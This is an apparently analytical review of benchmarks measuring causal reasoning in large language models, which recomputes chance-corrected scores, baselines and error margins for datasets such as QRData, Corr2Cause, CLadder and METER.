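Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, examined 39 datasets and tasks and found faults in many of them. Several of the faults should *lower* a model's score:

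- **Direct and indirect causes.** Suppose A causes B and B causes C, with no arrow from A to C. "Does A cause C?" could fairly get a yes, because A is an indirect cause, or a no, because the graph has no such arrow. This can happen whenever a test takes a causal graph and asks about two variables at a time.
- **Faulty reference answers.** One dataset asks why a boyfriend called to comfort a woman who had sent him a crying emoticon. The reference explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions.
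- **Unsuitable marking.** Some tests grade an explanation by how many words it shares with the reference. A model that wrote that the boyfriend was worried would share hardly any words with the sentence about emoticons.
- **Unnatural problems.** Corr2Cause, which supplied about half of QRText's causal questions, uses letters for variables and lists which of them are related. Yang and colleagues suspect that people who don't know the relevant algorithm would fail as well.

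But the fault they stress most, that models can answer many of the questions from memory, would *raise* scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of the Tübingen pairs, a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. Yang and colleagues also list the neuropathic pain data, the source of 100 questions in QRData, among the datasets that models can answer from memory. Models can often guess from the order of events too, because stories usually mention causes before their effects. Some questions offer only "cause" and "effect" as options.

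The review therefore gives good reason to distrust causal scores, but less reason to think they are too low. It also includes no statistical questions for comparison. Faults in the tests can explain the gap only if they affect causal questions more than statistical ones.

The most promising explanation is that causal questions may leave more room for disagreement about the right answer. Once someone has defined a mean, there is little left to argue about. Wang and colleagues note that causal conclusions require further assumptions. A question that leaves those assumptions unstated may have several defensible answers, but the answer key accepts only one. The word "cause" is also less settled than "mean". *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) describes how different ideas of causality lead to different schemes for labelling causes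 in text. A model that reasons well by one scheme could therefore lose marks under another.

Format differs as well, but it can't be the whole story, because GPT-4's gap in QRData appeared among both multiple-choice and numerical questions.

The remaining explanation is that the causal questions are harder, and the best evidence is that graduate students also scored 20 points lower on them than on the statistical ones. Messy files or vague wording could have made the causal questions harder, in which case the gap would be an artifact of the test. But they may also be harder because someone has to work out what to adjust for. That difficulty is part of causal inference, so a test without it would no longer measure causal inference.

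If the tests are mainly responsible, the gap should shrink when researchers match the two kinds of question for format and difficulty, and correcting the answer keys should raise causal scores more than statistical ones. Competent people should also show a gap about as large as the models'.

### More steps, more practice

In the hospital example, finding the recovery rate among treated patients takes two additions and a division. Finding the rate if everyone were treated also requires spotting the confounder and reweighting the groups, and a model can make a mistake at each of these extra steps.

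Errors of this kind add up quickly. Suppose that a model gets each step right 90% of the time and that a single mistake ruins the answer. It would get 0.9² = 81% of two-step questions right and 0.9⁶ = 53% of six-step questions. This is a gap of 28 points, not far from GPT-4's 32, without any weakness that is specific to causation. (The 90% is invented for illustration.)

However, counting steps isn't straightforward. For the infant health file, the worked solutions to the statistical and causal questions have four steps each, but building a causal model and weighting by propensity scores are more specialised skills than computing a mean and a margin of error. The explanation is more plausible if it includes unfamiliar steps as well as extra ones, in which case practice should help.

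Many researchers work on that assumption. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes models' inherent causal reasoning as limited and reviews a growing number of methods for improving it.

In the causal parrots study, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. When Zečević and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, it answered all 20 correctly. They caution that GPT-3 may have been copying the pattern of reasoning in the examples, and that two weaker models improved partly by answering yes every time, which alone would score 75%. Still, since a few examples raised GPT-3's score from 45% to 100%, a fundamental barrier probably did not cause its earlier mistakes.

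Step-by-step reasoning does not always help this much. On the news questions by Chi and colleagues, asking models to reason in steps changed their scores by at most two percentage points. The models were from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied how training affects whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether the answers got worse. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, which was not statistically significant, so its answers may hardly have depended on the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 80% to 64% for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Models that had only learned to imitate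 a stronger reasoning model's output did not show the same increase in dependence on their reasoning.

Fu and colleagues call this better "causal" structure, meaning that the reasoning causes the answer. They did not test whether models got better at questions about causes. Their result matters here because extra reasoning steps can help a model only if its answers depend on them.

Tools are a more awkward case. In QRData, letting GPT-4 run code raised its statistical score by 54 points and its causal score by only 4, so this tool created the gap instead of closing it. This fits the recall explanation, because code is of little use to a model that answers from memory. It may also fit the missing-steps explanation, because a code interpreter does the arithmetic but doesn't choose what to adjust for. If so, ready-made causal software should help more, and it did seem to help GPT-3.5.

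If models do worse on causal questions because they lack practice, training them on some causal problems should improve their answers to others with different structures and wording. But Zečević and colleagues think further training only gives models more causal facts to repeat. Higher scores on problems that resemble the training examples would fit both views, so telling the views apart requires problems that differ from those examples.

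### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations lead to different expectations on four points of fact:

1. How much of the gap remains after allowing for the different chances of guessing correctly?
2. Do scores fall from association to intervention to counterfactuals when the questions are otherwise alike?
3. When a model gets a causal question wrong, has it misjudged the causal problem or made a mistake in the calculation?
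4. Do models follow the evidence in a question when it contradicts what people generally believe about causes?

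## How much of the gap remains after allowing for guessing

Allowing for guessing makes the gap in QRData larger. GPT-4 with the code interpreter scored 78.9% on statistical questions and 46.8% on causal ones, a gap of 32 percentage points. After the correction, the scores are about 75% and 27%, a gap of 48 points. Most of the causal questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses raised the causal score more than the statistical one.

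### Computing the random baseline

Someone who picks at random among m options is right 1/m of the time. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, call this expected accuracy the standard random baseline. For numerical questions, Liu and colleagues set the baseline at zero, because a random number would rarely be within 3% of the correct answer. The baseline for a mixed set of questions is the average of their individual baselines.

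QRData has 269 causal questions. Of the 100 on neuropathic pain, 50 offer two options (A causes B, or B causes A) and 50 add a third, that there is no causal relationship. The 50 cytometry questions also have three options, and the 50 sea-ice questions have a fourth, that each variable causes the other. Random guessing should get about 71 of these 200 questions right (50/2 + 100/3 + 50/4). About five other causal questions are multiple choice, which raises the total to roughly 73. Guessing should add nothing on the 64 numerical questions, so the baseline is about 73/269, or 27.2%.

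The number of multiple-choice questions of each type can be calculated from the published baselines. Guessing scores 35.7% on the multiple-choice causal questions and 27.2% on all the causal questions, so 27.2/35.7 = 76% of the causal questions must be multiple choice, or 205 of 269. That leaves 43 multiple-choice questions among the 142 statistical ones, or 30%. The statistical baseline of 15.0% equals 21 correct guesses, about half of 43, so nearly all of those questions must have only two options, such as yes and no.

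### The chance-corrected score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, where it succeeds at the baseline rate b. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × b

and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (a − b) / (1 − b)

On a true-or-false test, an accuracy of 80% becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 60% after adjusting for guessing. A student who knew 60 answers out of 100 and tossed a coin for the other 40 would get 80 right on average. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies the same rescaling to tests with different formats, on the grounds that raw rates reflect both a model's behaviour and the test's format.

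The formula assumes that the model answers every question, and that it either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. For a mixed set, it also assumes that the model knows the same share of the questions in each format. If it doesn't, the result is an average of the corrected scores for each format that gives numerical questions more weight than multiple-choice ones.

For GPT-4 with the code interpreter, the correction works out like this:

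Statistical: (0.789 − 0.150) / (1 − 0.150) = 0.75

Causal: (0.468 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272) = 0.27

The same calculation for other rows of the results, in percent (rounded only at the end):

| Method | Model | Statistical, corrected | Causal, corrected | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Gemini-Pro | 12 | 11 | −10 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4 | 11 | 21 | −18 | −10 |
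| Program of thoughts | Deepseek-coder | 36 | 7 | 13 | 29 |
| Program of thoughts | GPT-4 | 68 | 13 | 36 | 54 |
| ReAct | Gemini-Pro | 31 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
| ReAct | GPT-4 | 64 | 33 | 18 | 30 |
| Code interpreter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54 | 5 | 29 | 48 |
| Code interpreter | GPT-4 | 75 | 27 | 32 | 48 |
| Graduate students | – | 87 | 57 | 20 | 30 |

The students' gap widens too, from 20 points to 30, assuming their 50 questions had the same mix of formats as the full set. GPT-4 with ReAct has the same gap as the students, although it scores more than 20 points lower on both kinds of question.

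### The effect of answer format

Answer format distorts the raw gap much as severity distorted the hospital's recovery rates. GPT-4 with the code interpreter scores 35 points lower on causal questions than on statistical ones when the answers are multiple choice (51% against 86%) and 41 points lower when they are numerical (34% against 76%), but only 32 points lower when the two formats are combined. The combined gap is smaller because the model does better on multiple choice for both statistical and causal questions, and the causal set has far more multiple-choice questions. Over the whole benchmark, it does slightly worse on multiple choice than on numerical answers (56.9% against 59.5%) because most of the multiple-choice questions are causal.

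By the adjustment formula, if both kinds of question had QRData's overall mix of 60% multiple choice and 40% numerical, GPT-4's accuracy would be 82% on statistical questions and 44% on causal ones, a gap of 38 points. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses lowers these figures to 72% and 23% and widens the gap to 49 points.

On the numerical questions alone, the gap is 41 points. This figure needs no correction for guessing, so it doesn't depend on the know-or-guess assumption. A reasonable estimate of the gap for GPT-4 with the code interpreter is therefore between 40 and 50 points, and guessing doesn't explain any of it.

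Question format also explains why GPT-4 scored higher on causal questions than on statistical ones with chain-of-thought prompting, since without code it got only 8 of the 163 numerical questions right. A model that got every multiple-choice question right and every numerical one wrong would score 30% on QRData's statistical questions and 76% on its causal ones. Correcting for guessing would change these scores to 18% and 67%, so the correction can't fix a comparison in which a model fails at one format for reasons specific to that format.

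Without code, GPT-4 got 35 statistical questions right in total. At most 8 of these were numerical, so it got at least 27 of the 43 multiple-choice ones right (63%). It got at most 115 of the 205 causal multiple-choice questions right (56%). The reversal in the raw scores therefore disappears when only multiple-choice questions are compared, though either score could be higher after correcting for guessing.

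### Scores below chance

Liu and colleagues claim that models beat guessing by a wider margin on statistical questions than on causal ones, and this holds for 23 of their 24 combinations of model and method. But many of those 23 support the claim only weakly, because the models often scored below chance: in 15 of the 24 combinations on causal questions and in 6 on statistical ones.

Models probably score below chance most often because they fail to give a usable answer, whereas a random guesser always picks an option. Llama-2-chat with program-of-thoughts prompting got 6.1% of the multiple-choice questions right, when guessing would have got 38.1%. Liu and colleagues report that only about a quarter of the programs written by open models not specialised in code ran successfully. Faulty reasoning may sometimes be the cause instead, since a model that mistakes correlation for causation will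 reliably choose a causal link where there is none.

A system that never produced an answer would count as better at statistics by the margin test that Liu and colleagues use, because its score of 0% would be 15 points below chance on statistical questions and 27 points below on causal ones. If we keep only the combinations that beat chance on both kinds of question, nine remain, and eight of them do better on statistical questions. The conclusion still holds, but with much less evidence than "all models" suggests.

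### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its scores would vary if the researchers had drawn different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy a on n questions as √(a(1 − a)/n), and that of a difference between two separate scores as the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4's raw gap:

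Statistical: √(0.789 × 0.211 / 142) = 3.4 points

Causal: √(0.468 × 0.532 / 269) = 3.0 points

Gap: √(3.4² + 3.0²) = 4.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives the raw gap a margin of ±9 points. Correcting for guessing increases both the gap and its margin of error, so the corrected gap is 48 ± 11 points.

The students' gap is far less certain. Their average scores imply that about 18 of their 50 questions were statistical and 32 causal. With that split, the raw gap is 20 ± 22 points and the gap corrected for guessing is 30 ± 28. Even these margins may be too narrow, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula tends to understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The students might have had almost no gap, or one larger than GPT-4's, so their scores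 are weak evidence about how much harder the causal questions are.

GPT-4's margin may also be too small, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Three datasets supplied 200 of the 269 causal questions, so if GPT-4 is bad at protein signals, it may get dozens of questions wrong for that one reason. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large on three existing tests. Nobody has published the question-by-question scores needed to do this for QRData. If the margin tripled, the raw gap would be 32 ± 27. That range is still above zero, but we could infer little from it about the size of the gap on causal questions from other fields.

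Yauney and Mimno point out that researchers treat the random baseline as a single number, although the scores of random guessers follow a binomial distribution around it. On QRData's causal questions, 95% of guessers would score between about 22% and 32%. GPT-3.5 scored 31.2% with the code interpreter, which falls inside that range, so guessing alone could explain its score.

The best of several guessers will score higher still. Yauney and Mimno calculate that on a test of 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. By the same reasoning, the best of 24 guessers, one for each combination that Liu and colleagues tried, would score about 32% on the causal questions. Deepseek-coder's best score was 32.3%. Only GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro clearly did better than that, so only their scores are evidence that any model of the time could answer QRData's causal questions.

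### Corr2Cause, where most answers are "no"

A model can beat the random baseline by always giving the most common answer. In QRData, half of the three-option pain questions concern pairs with no causal relationship, so always choosing that option would score 50% on them instead of 33%. The imbalance is much greater in Corr2Cause, a dataset built to test causal reasoning without background knowledge (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*).

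Each question in Corr2Cause describes a closed system of two to six variables, states which ones are correlated and which are independent, and proposes a causal claim. The answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every causal graph that fits the description. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example in which A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the question is whether A directly causes C.

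If C caused both A and B, or lay on a path from one to the other, A and B would be correlated. The only graph left has arrows from A and B into C, so the answer is yes. If instead A and B are correlated but become independent once we know C, three graphs fit: A → C → B, B → C → A, and A ← C → B. A causes C in only one of them, so the answer is no.

A single counterexample is enough to make the answer "no", so only 3% of the answers are "yes" for systems of three variables and 19% for systems of six. In the test questions that Jin and colleagues used, 15.2% of the answers were "yes", so a program that always printed "no" would be 84.8% accurate. None of their 17 models beat this, and the one that equalled it, GPT-3 Ada, identified none of the true claims.

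Jin and colleagues therefore rank models by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true claims that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0, but always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 26.4, with a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 100%. GPT-3 Curie has exactly these scores. Only seven of the 17 models had a higher F1, and five of those were within 1.5 points of 26.4. The other two were GPT-4, which scored 29.1, and an older model called BART MNLI, which had the highest score at 33.4.

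Jin and colleagues describe one random baseline in the original study as choosing "yes" half the time, but report an F1 of 20.4, a recall of 31% and an accuracy of 63% for it. A fair coin would have a recall and accuracy of about 50% and an F1 of 23.3. The published figures fit a guesser that answers "yes" about a third of the time. The difference in F1 is small, but GPT-3.5's F1 of 21.7 is above the published baseline and below the fair coin's score.

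A fairer baseline for such a test takes the model's own habits into account. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, uses the accuracy expected from a guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does, but at random. For GPT-4 on Corr2Cause, which answered "yes" to about 35% of the questions, this is

0.35 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.61

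GPT-4's actual accuracy was 64.6%. With b = 0.61, the correction formula gives a score of 10%. Statisticians call this corrected score Cohen's kappa. Always giving the same answer, or guessing by flipping a fair or biased coin, would score 0.

Later models do much better. The corrected scores here follow from the published accuracy, precision, recall and F1:

| System | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Corrected (%) |
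|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 84.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 15.2 | 26.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 64.6 | 29.1 | 10 |
| BART MNLI | 78.5 | 33.4 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 90.1 | 66.3 | 60 |
| o3-mini, four separate prompts | 95.3 | 83.8 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.8 | 39.2 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.6 | 85.4 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, graph written out first | 96.5 | 88.6 | 86 |

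*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports the scores for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports those for Qwen and GPT-5.4-mini. These later studies used a cleaned version of the test, in which 180 of the 1,162 answers are "yes". Accuracy reveals little here. Qwen3.5-9B got only three more questions right than a program that always printed "no" would have, even though it found about a third of the true claims.

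The later models' prompts also explained the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for causal discovery that starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the connections that the independences rule out, and then works out the direction of the remaining connections where it can. The main 2023 results came without such instructions, so the rise from 29 to 85 reflects both better models and better prompts. When Sun and colleagues replaced the instructions with a bare request for a causal analysis, F1 fell from 86 to 36 for a larger Qwen model that wrote out the graph before answering.

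High scores on Corr2Cause have been misleading before. Jin and colleagues trained a model called RoBERTa-Large MNLI on the benchmark's training questions and raised its F1 to 94.7, but the F1 fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables. The newer results seem more robust. Without special training on the task, the larger Qwen model scored 73 on the original questions, 75 on reworded ones and 72 with renamed variables. In a pilot test on larger systems, using random graphs of seven variables, its F1 was only 28 when it answered directly but 92 when it wrote out the graph first.

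Corr2Cause has no statistical questions, so it can't show a gap by itself. But it supplied 96 of the 190 causal questions in QRText, the companion benchmark without data files, and the imbalance matters there. Liu and colleagues assumed that a guess on any of these 96 questions had a 50% chance of being right, which gives a random baseline of 25.3% for the causal questions. With that baseline, GPT-4's corrected scores on QRText are 86% for statistical questions and 25% for causal ones, a gap of 61 points.

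Liu and colleagues drew the 96 questions at random, so about 81 of the answers should be "no". A program that answered "no" to all of them and got every other causal question wrong would score about 43%. GPT-4 with the code interpreter scored 44.2%. It may have reached its answers in a quite different way, but the score alone is very little evidence of causal reasoning.

### What a baseline cannot correct

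Models can often rule out a wrong option without being able to identify the answer. On a three-option question, this raises the chance of guessing correctly from 33% to 50%. A model that always ruled out one wrong option and then guessed between the other two would have a chance-corrected score of 25%, close to GPT-4's 23% on QRData's multiple-choice causal questions.

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, describes a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question can infer that it is about recycling and choose the can. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model scored 51% on a ten-option test of questions about images without seeing either the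 images or the questions, compared with a standard baseline for guessing of 10%.

Shortcuts like these would probably make QRData's corrected gap too small. Nearly all of its multiple-choice statistical questions have only two options, so ruling out one gives the answer. Most of the causal ones have three or four, so partial knowledge can raise the score more. But wrong options can also be tempting, and a model that falls for them will do worse than one that guesses at random.

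A guessing baseline depends only on the number of options, so it doesn't correct for difficulty either. The baseline is 50% for any yes-or-no question, whether it asks if a trial's treatment group did better than its control group or if a problem with one spinal nerve causes a problem with another. Zeng and colleagues removed faulty discovery questions in which the supposed cause and effect were the same item, but the original baseline includes them as ordinary three- or four-option questions. To find out how much of the remaining 40 to 50 points comes from causation, researchers need statistical and causal questions that are otherwise alike.

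## Whether scores fall from association to intervention to counterfactuals

If models do badly on causal questions because the questions are causal, accuracy should fall from association to intervention and again from intervention to counterfactuals, at least when the questions are otherwise alike. Most benchmarks that cover these levels show lower scores on counterfactuals than on interventions. The drop from association to intervention is much less consistent, and in some tests models do better on interventions than on associations.

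### CaLM: 28 models and 46 tasks

The broadest comparison is CaLM, the 2024 benchmark in which Chen and colleagues placed causal discovery below association in the causal hierarchy. They tested 28 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on 46 tasks in English and Chinese, with nine prompt styles. They concluded that models do better on discovery and association than on intervention and counterfactuals.

The association level, however, has only two of the 46 tasks, while discovery has ten and intervention and counterfactuals have 17 each. Both association tasks are yes-or-no questions. All 14 tasks that require calculating a probability are at the two higher levels, four in intervention and ten in counterfactuals. A model that reasoned equally well at every level but was bad at arithmetic would therefore score lower at each higher level.

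GPT-4's average scores over the nine prompts, in percent, show how much this matters:

| Level | No calculated probabilities | Some or all answers are calculated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | Causal attribution 91.8; abstract reasoning 88.3; pairwise discovery 79.1; event causality 65.6 | – |
| Association | Explaining away 67.9; correlation 59.1 | – |
| Intervention | Front-door variables 77.2; instrumental variables 74.8; back-door variables 71.6; collider bias 62.7 | Average treatment effect 54.8; controlled direct effect 41.9 |
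| Counterfactuals | Counterfactual reasoning 76.9; actual causality 65.6 | Effect on the treated 40.9; probability of necessity 14.5; probability of sufficiency 12.6 |

GPT-4's scores in the middle column don't fall after association. They average 64% for association, 72% for intervention and 71% for counterfactuals. But the column omits two tasks with lower scores. One is an intervention task about whether an effect is identifiable, on which GPT-4 averaged below 50%, no better than guessing. The other is a counterfactual task that requires written explanations, on which no model scored above 63.4% with any prompt. Including them would probably bring all three averages to roughly 65%.

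Most of the decline is in the right-hand column. Questions about the probability of necessity, like the one about the hospital patient who recovered but might have done so anyway, ask for the lower and upper bounds of that probability. In the patient's case, the bounds were 20% and 100%. GPT-4's score of 14.5% could reflect trouble with counterfactuals, long calculations, or both.

The association scores look even worse after correcting for guessing. The 59.1% on the yes-or-no correlation questions becomes only 18%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The questions about instrumental variables ask for a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. The published example has three options, and if all of these questions do, GPT-4's 74.8% becomes 62%.

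One of the correlation questions helps explain the low score. In an imaginary household, the probability that the husband sets the alarm clock is 74%, the probability that he sets it and it rings is 51%, and the probability that he doesn't set it and it rings is 9%. The model has to say whether the alarm is less likely to ring when he has set it, which requires comparing 0.51 / 0.74 = 69% with 0.09 / 0.26 = 35%.

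The published example for the average treatment effect, an intervention question, is easier than the association question, which takes two divisions and a comparison. The chance of excellent fitness is 25.98% for people who exercise little and 53.14% for people who exercise a lot. The example has no confounder, so one subtraction gives the effect of switching to little exercise: 0.2598 − 0.5314 = −0.2716.

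GPT-4 scored 20 points higher on pairwise causal discovery than on correlation, but the discovery questions, unlike those in QRData, don't involve working out causes from data. A typical pairwise question is whether lava flowed from a volcano because the volcano erupted or because it was dormant. In other discovery tasks, the model is given the arrows of a causal graph and must decide whether one variable causes another.

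The order of the scores also depends on the prompt. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 92.8% on the average treatment effect and 89.9% on the effect on the treated. No model scored above 68.0% on correlation with any prompt. Taking the best score on each kind of question and averaging within each level gives 84% for discovery, 79% for association, 84% for intervention and 69% for counterfactuals. Picking the best of about 250 combinations of model and prompt inflates the average at every level, but it shows that how much trouble models had with interventions depended on the model and prompt.

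### CLadder: yes or no at every level

CLadder, which supplied some of QRText's causal questions, avoids the mixture of answer types because all of its roughly 10,000 questions have yes-or-no answers. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the original results show that even frontier models make systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals. But models could make these errors and still do no worse on those questions than on questions about association.

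Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, gave five small models 500 CLadder questions from each level, all with everyday variables such as smoking. The accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 49.4 | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.0 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
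| Average | 50.8 | 61.8 | 56.0 |

All five models scored highest on interventions and lowest on association, where most did about as well as guessing. The answer format probably contributed. Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so the models could not write out a calculation, which is a serious handicap on a question like the one about the alarm clock.

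On some intervention questions, a model can guess well without calculating. The average score was 72.0% on questions about the average treatment effect, such as whether smoking causes cancer, but 53.1% on questions about which variables to adjust for. When Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with symbols such as X1 and X2, the average score for interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, while the score for association stayed at 51%. Much of the advantage on interventions therefore came from familiar names. Without them, scores at the three levels were within about three points of each other and close to chance.

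*Compressed Causal Reasoning* (Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan, 2025) found no steady fall in scores across the three levels. It studied quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Before quantization, Llama-3-8B scored 51.3% on association, 50.7% on intervention and 51.7% on counterfactuals, with 1,000 CLadder questions at each level. Quantization changed each score by less than one point.

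The 95% confidence intervals for all three levels include 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so the model may have had no causal reasoning to lose. Compression wouldn't change the accuracy of guessing, so these results are weak evidence for Nwaiwu and colleagues' interpretation that causal reasoning survives compression. For the same reason, the results are almost no help in determining which level is hardest.

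### METER: three questions about one passage

Questions at different levels usually concern different stories, and some stories are harder than others. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by asking three questions about each of 4,145 short passages, one each on causal discovery, intervention and counterfactuals. Every question has five options, so random guessing would score 20% at each level.

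One passage describes a heart patient with a blocked artery. The discovery question asks what caused the shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the passage states that it was the blockage. The intervention question asks what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to reopen the artery. The counterfactual question asks whether less heart muscle would have died if the doctors had found the blockage at the first screening. The answer is yes, because the passage explains that the damage built up over four hours without treatment.

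To make the questions hard to answer from memory, Li and colleagues started with known pairs of causes and effects and removed any pair that one of three strong models recognised as causal without seeing the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the questions and the wrong options, and people edited and filtered them. The main results without worked examples in the prompt, in percent:

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
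|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Scores fall from association to intervention, and again from intervention to counterfactuals, for every model in the table and every style of prompt that Li and colleagues tried. With this many questions, sampling error is less than two points either way. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%, but that was still seven points below its intervention score.

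The human scores make METER's decline more convincing than CaLM's. From discovery to counterfactuals, human scores fell 5 points and Gemini 3 Pro's fell 20, so worse questions at the higher levels can't fully explain the decline. Question quality is a concern because the answers to the discovery questions come from human annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other questions. But people agreed with the answer key on 91% of the counterfactual questions, so errors in the key can explain only a small part of the models' losses.

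METER does not test the step from association to intervention. Li and colleagues treat causal discovery as the association level, but answering their discovery questions means identifying a cause that the passage describes, which is closer to reading comprehension than to statistics. Qwen3-4B did as well on these questions as a model eight times its size. The step from intervention to counterfactuals is more informative. GPT-5's score fell by 10 points, Gemini 3 Pro's by 9 and people's by 2.

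Even that comparison may not measure counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's full sense. In the heart example, the model does not have to infer a hidden state from what happened. It only needs to take the passage's information about the damage and apply it to an earlier time. By the standard of Vashishtha and colleagues, the example is therefore close to an intervention question worded as a counterfactual, although the model does have to set aside a fact it has just read.

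The errors suggest that models have difficulty with counterfactual questions. When Gemini 3 Flash got a discovery question wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant statement (46% of errors). On counterfactual questions, 51% of its errors were statements that the passage did not support, and 26% contradicted the passage or the question's premise, compared with 12% on discovery questions. Li and colleagues describe this as declining faithfulness to the passage.

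The researchers also traced how strongly different parts of the text influenced the option that Qwen3-4B chose. Among correct answers, the influence of the relevant evidence was 0.169 on discovery questions and 0.110 on counterfactuals. A gap is to be expected because the answer to a discovery question is itself an event from the passage, so the difference may not mean that the model relies more on general knowledge for counterfactuals. When the researchers added the relevant sentences to the prompt separately, scores rose by 3 points on discovery, 2.5 on intervention and 4.6 on counterfactuals. Failing to find the evidence therefore seems to be only a small part of the problem.

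### CausalT3: judging claims that contain traps

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, used a benchmark called CausalT3, in which models judge claims about short scenarios. Many of the scenarios contain a trap, such as a confounder or Simpson's paradox. The association and intervention questions have two possible verdicts. The counterfactual questions have three (valid, invalid, or conditional on something that the scenario leaves open), so guessing scores 33% instead of 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the chance-corrected score in brackets:

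| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0 (90) | 61.8 (24) | 54.5 (32) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100.0 (100) | 98.0 (96) | 71.5 (57) |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0 (90) | 87.8 (76) | 59.5 (39) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.0 (36) | 81.6 (63) | 31.0 (−4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 (60) | 96.7 (93) | 56.0 (34) |

The three GPT models did worse on interventions than on association, while both Claude models did better on interventions. All five had their lowest raw scores on counterfactuals, but after correction for guessing, GPT-3.5 did slightly better on them than on interventions.

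The Claude models lost points on association because they rejected too many valid claims. Haiku rejected 60% of them and Sonnet 40%, while both rejected nearly all of the invalid ones. If most intervention claims are flawed, the same tendency to reject claims would raise scores there, which could explain why the models' scores rose. Chang describes the intervention cases as traps but does not report separate scores for valid and flawed claims for them.

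CausalT3's association questions are also unusual because they ask whether a *causal* conclusion follows from observational evidence, so a model has to account for confounders to answer them. In the hospital example, a pure association question would ask only for the two recovery rates, while a question like CausalT3's would ask whether the lower rate among treated patients shows that the treatment does harm.

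Hedging seems to explain much of GPT-5.2's low score on counterfactuals. It rejected only 20% of the invalid counterfactuals, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo, and Chang reports that it answered "conditional" 92% of the time. The 92% figure seems inconsistent with the error analysis, which attributes only 15 percentage points of its errors to excessive hedging and puts its accuracy at 59.5%. If both covered the same questions, most of the remaining "conditional" answers would have to be correct, and its accuracy would be higher. GPT-5.2 hedged less when a second model checked its answers against its own reasoning and sent back those that didn't match. Part of its low score may therefore come from how it chooses a verdict rather than from a failure to understand the scenario.

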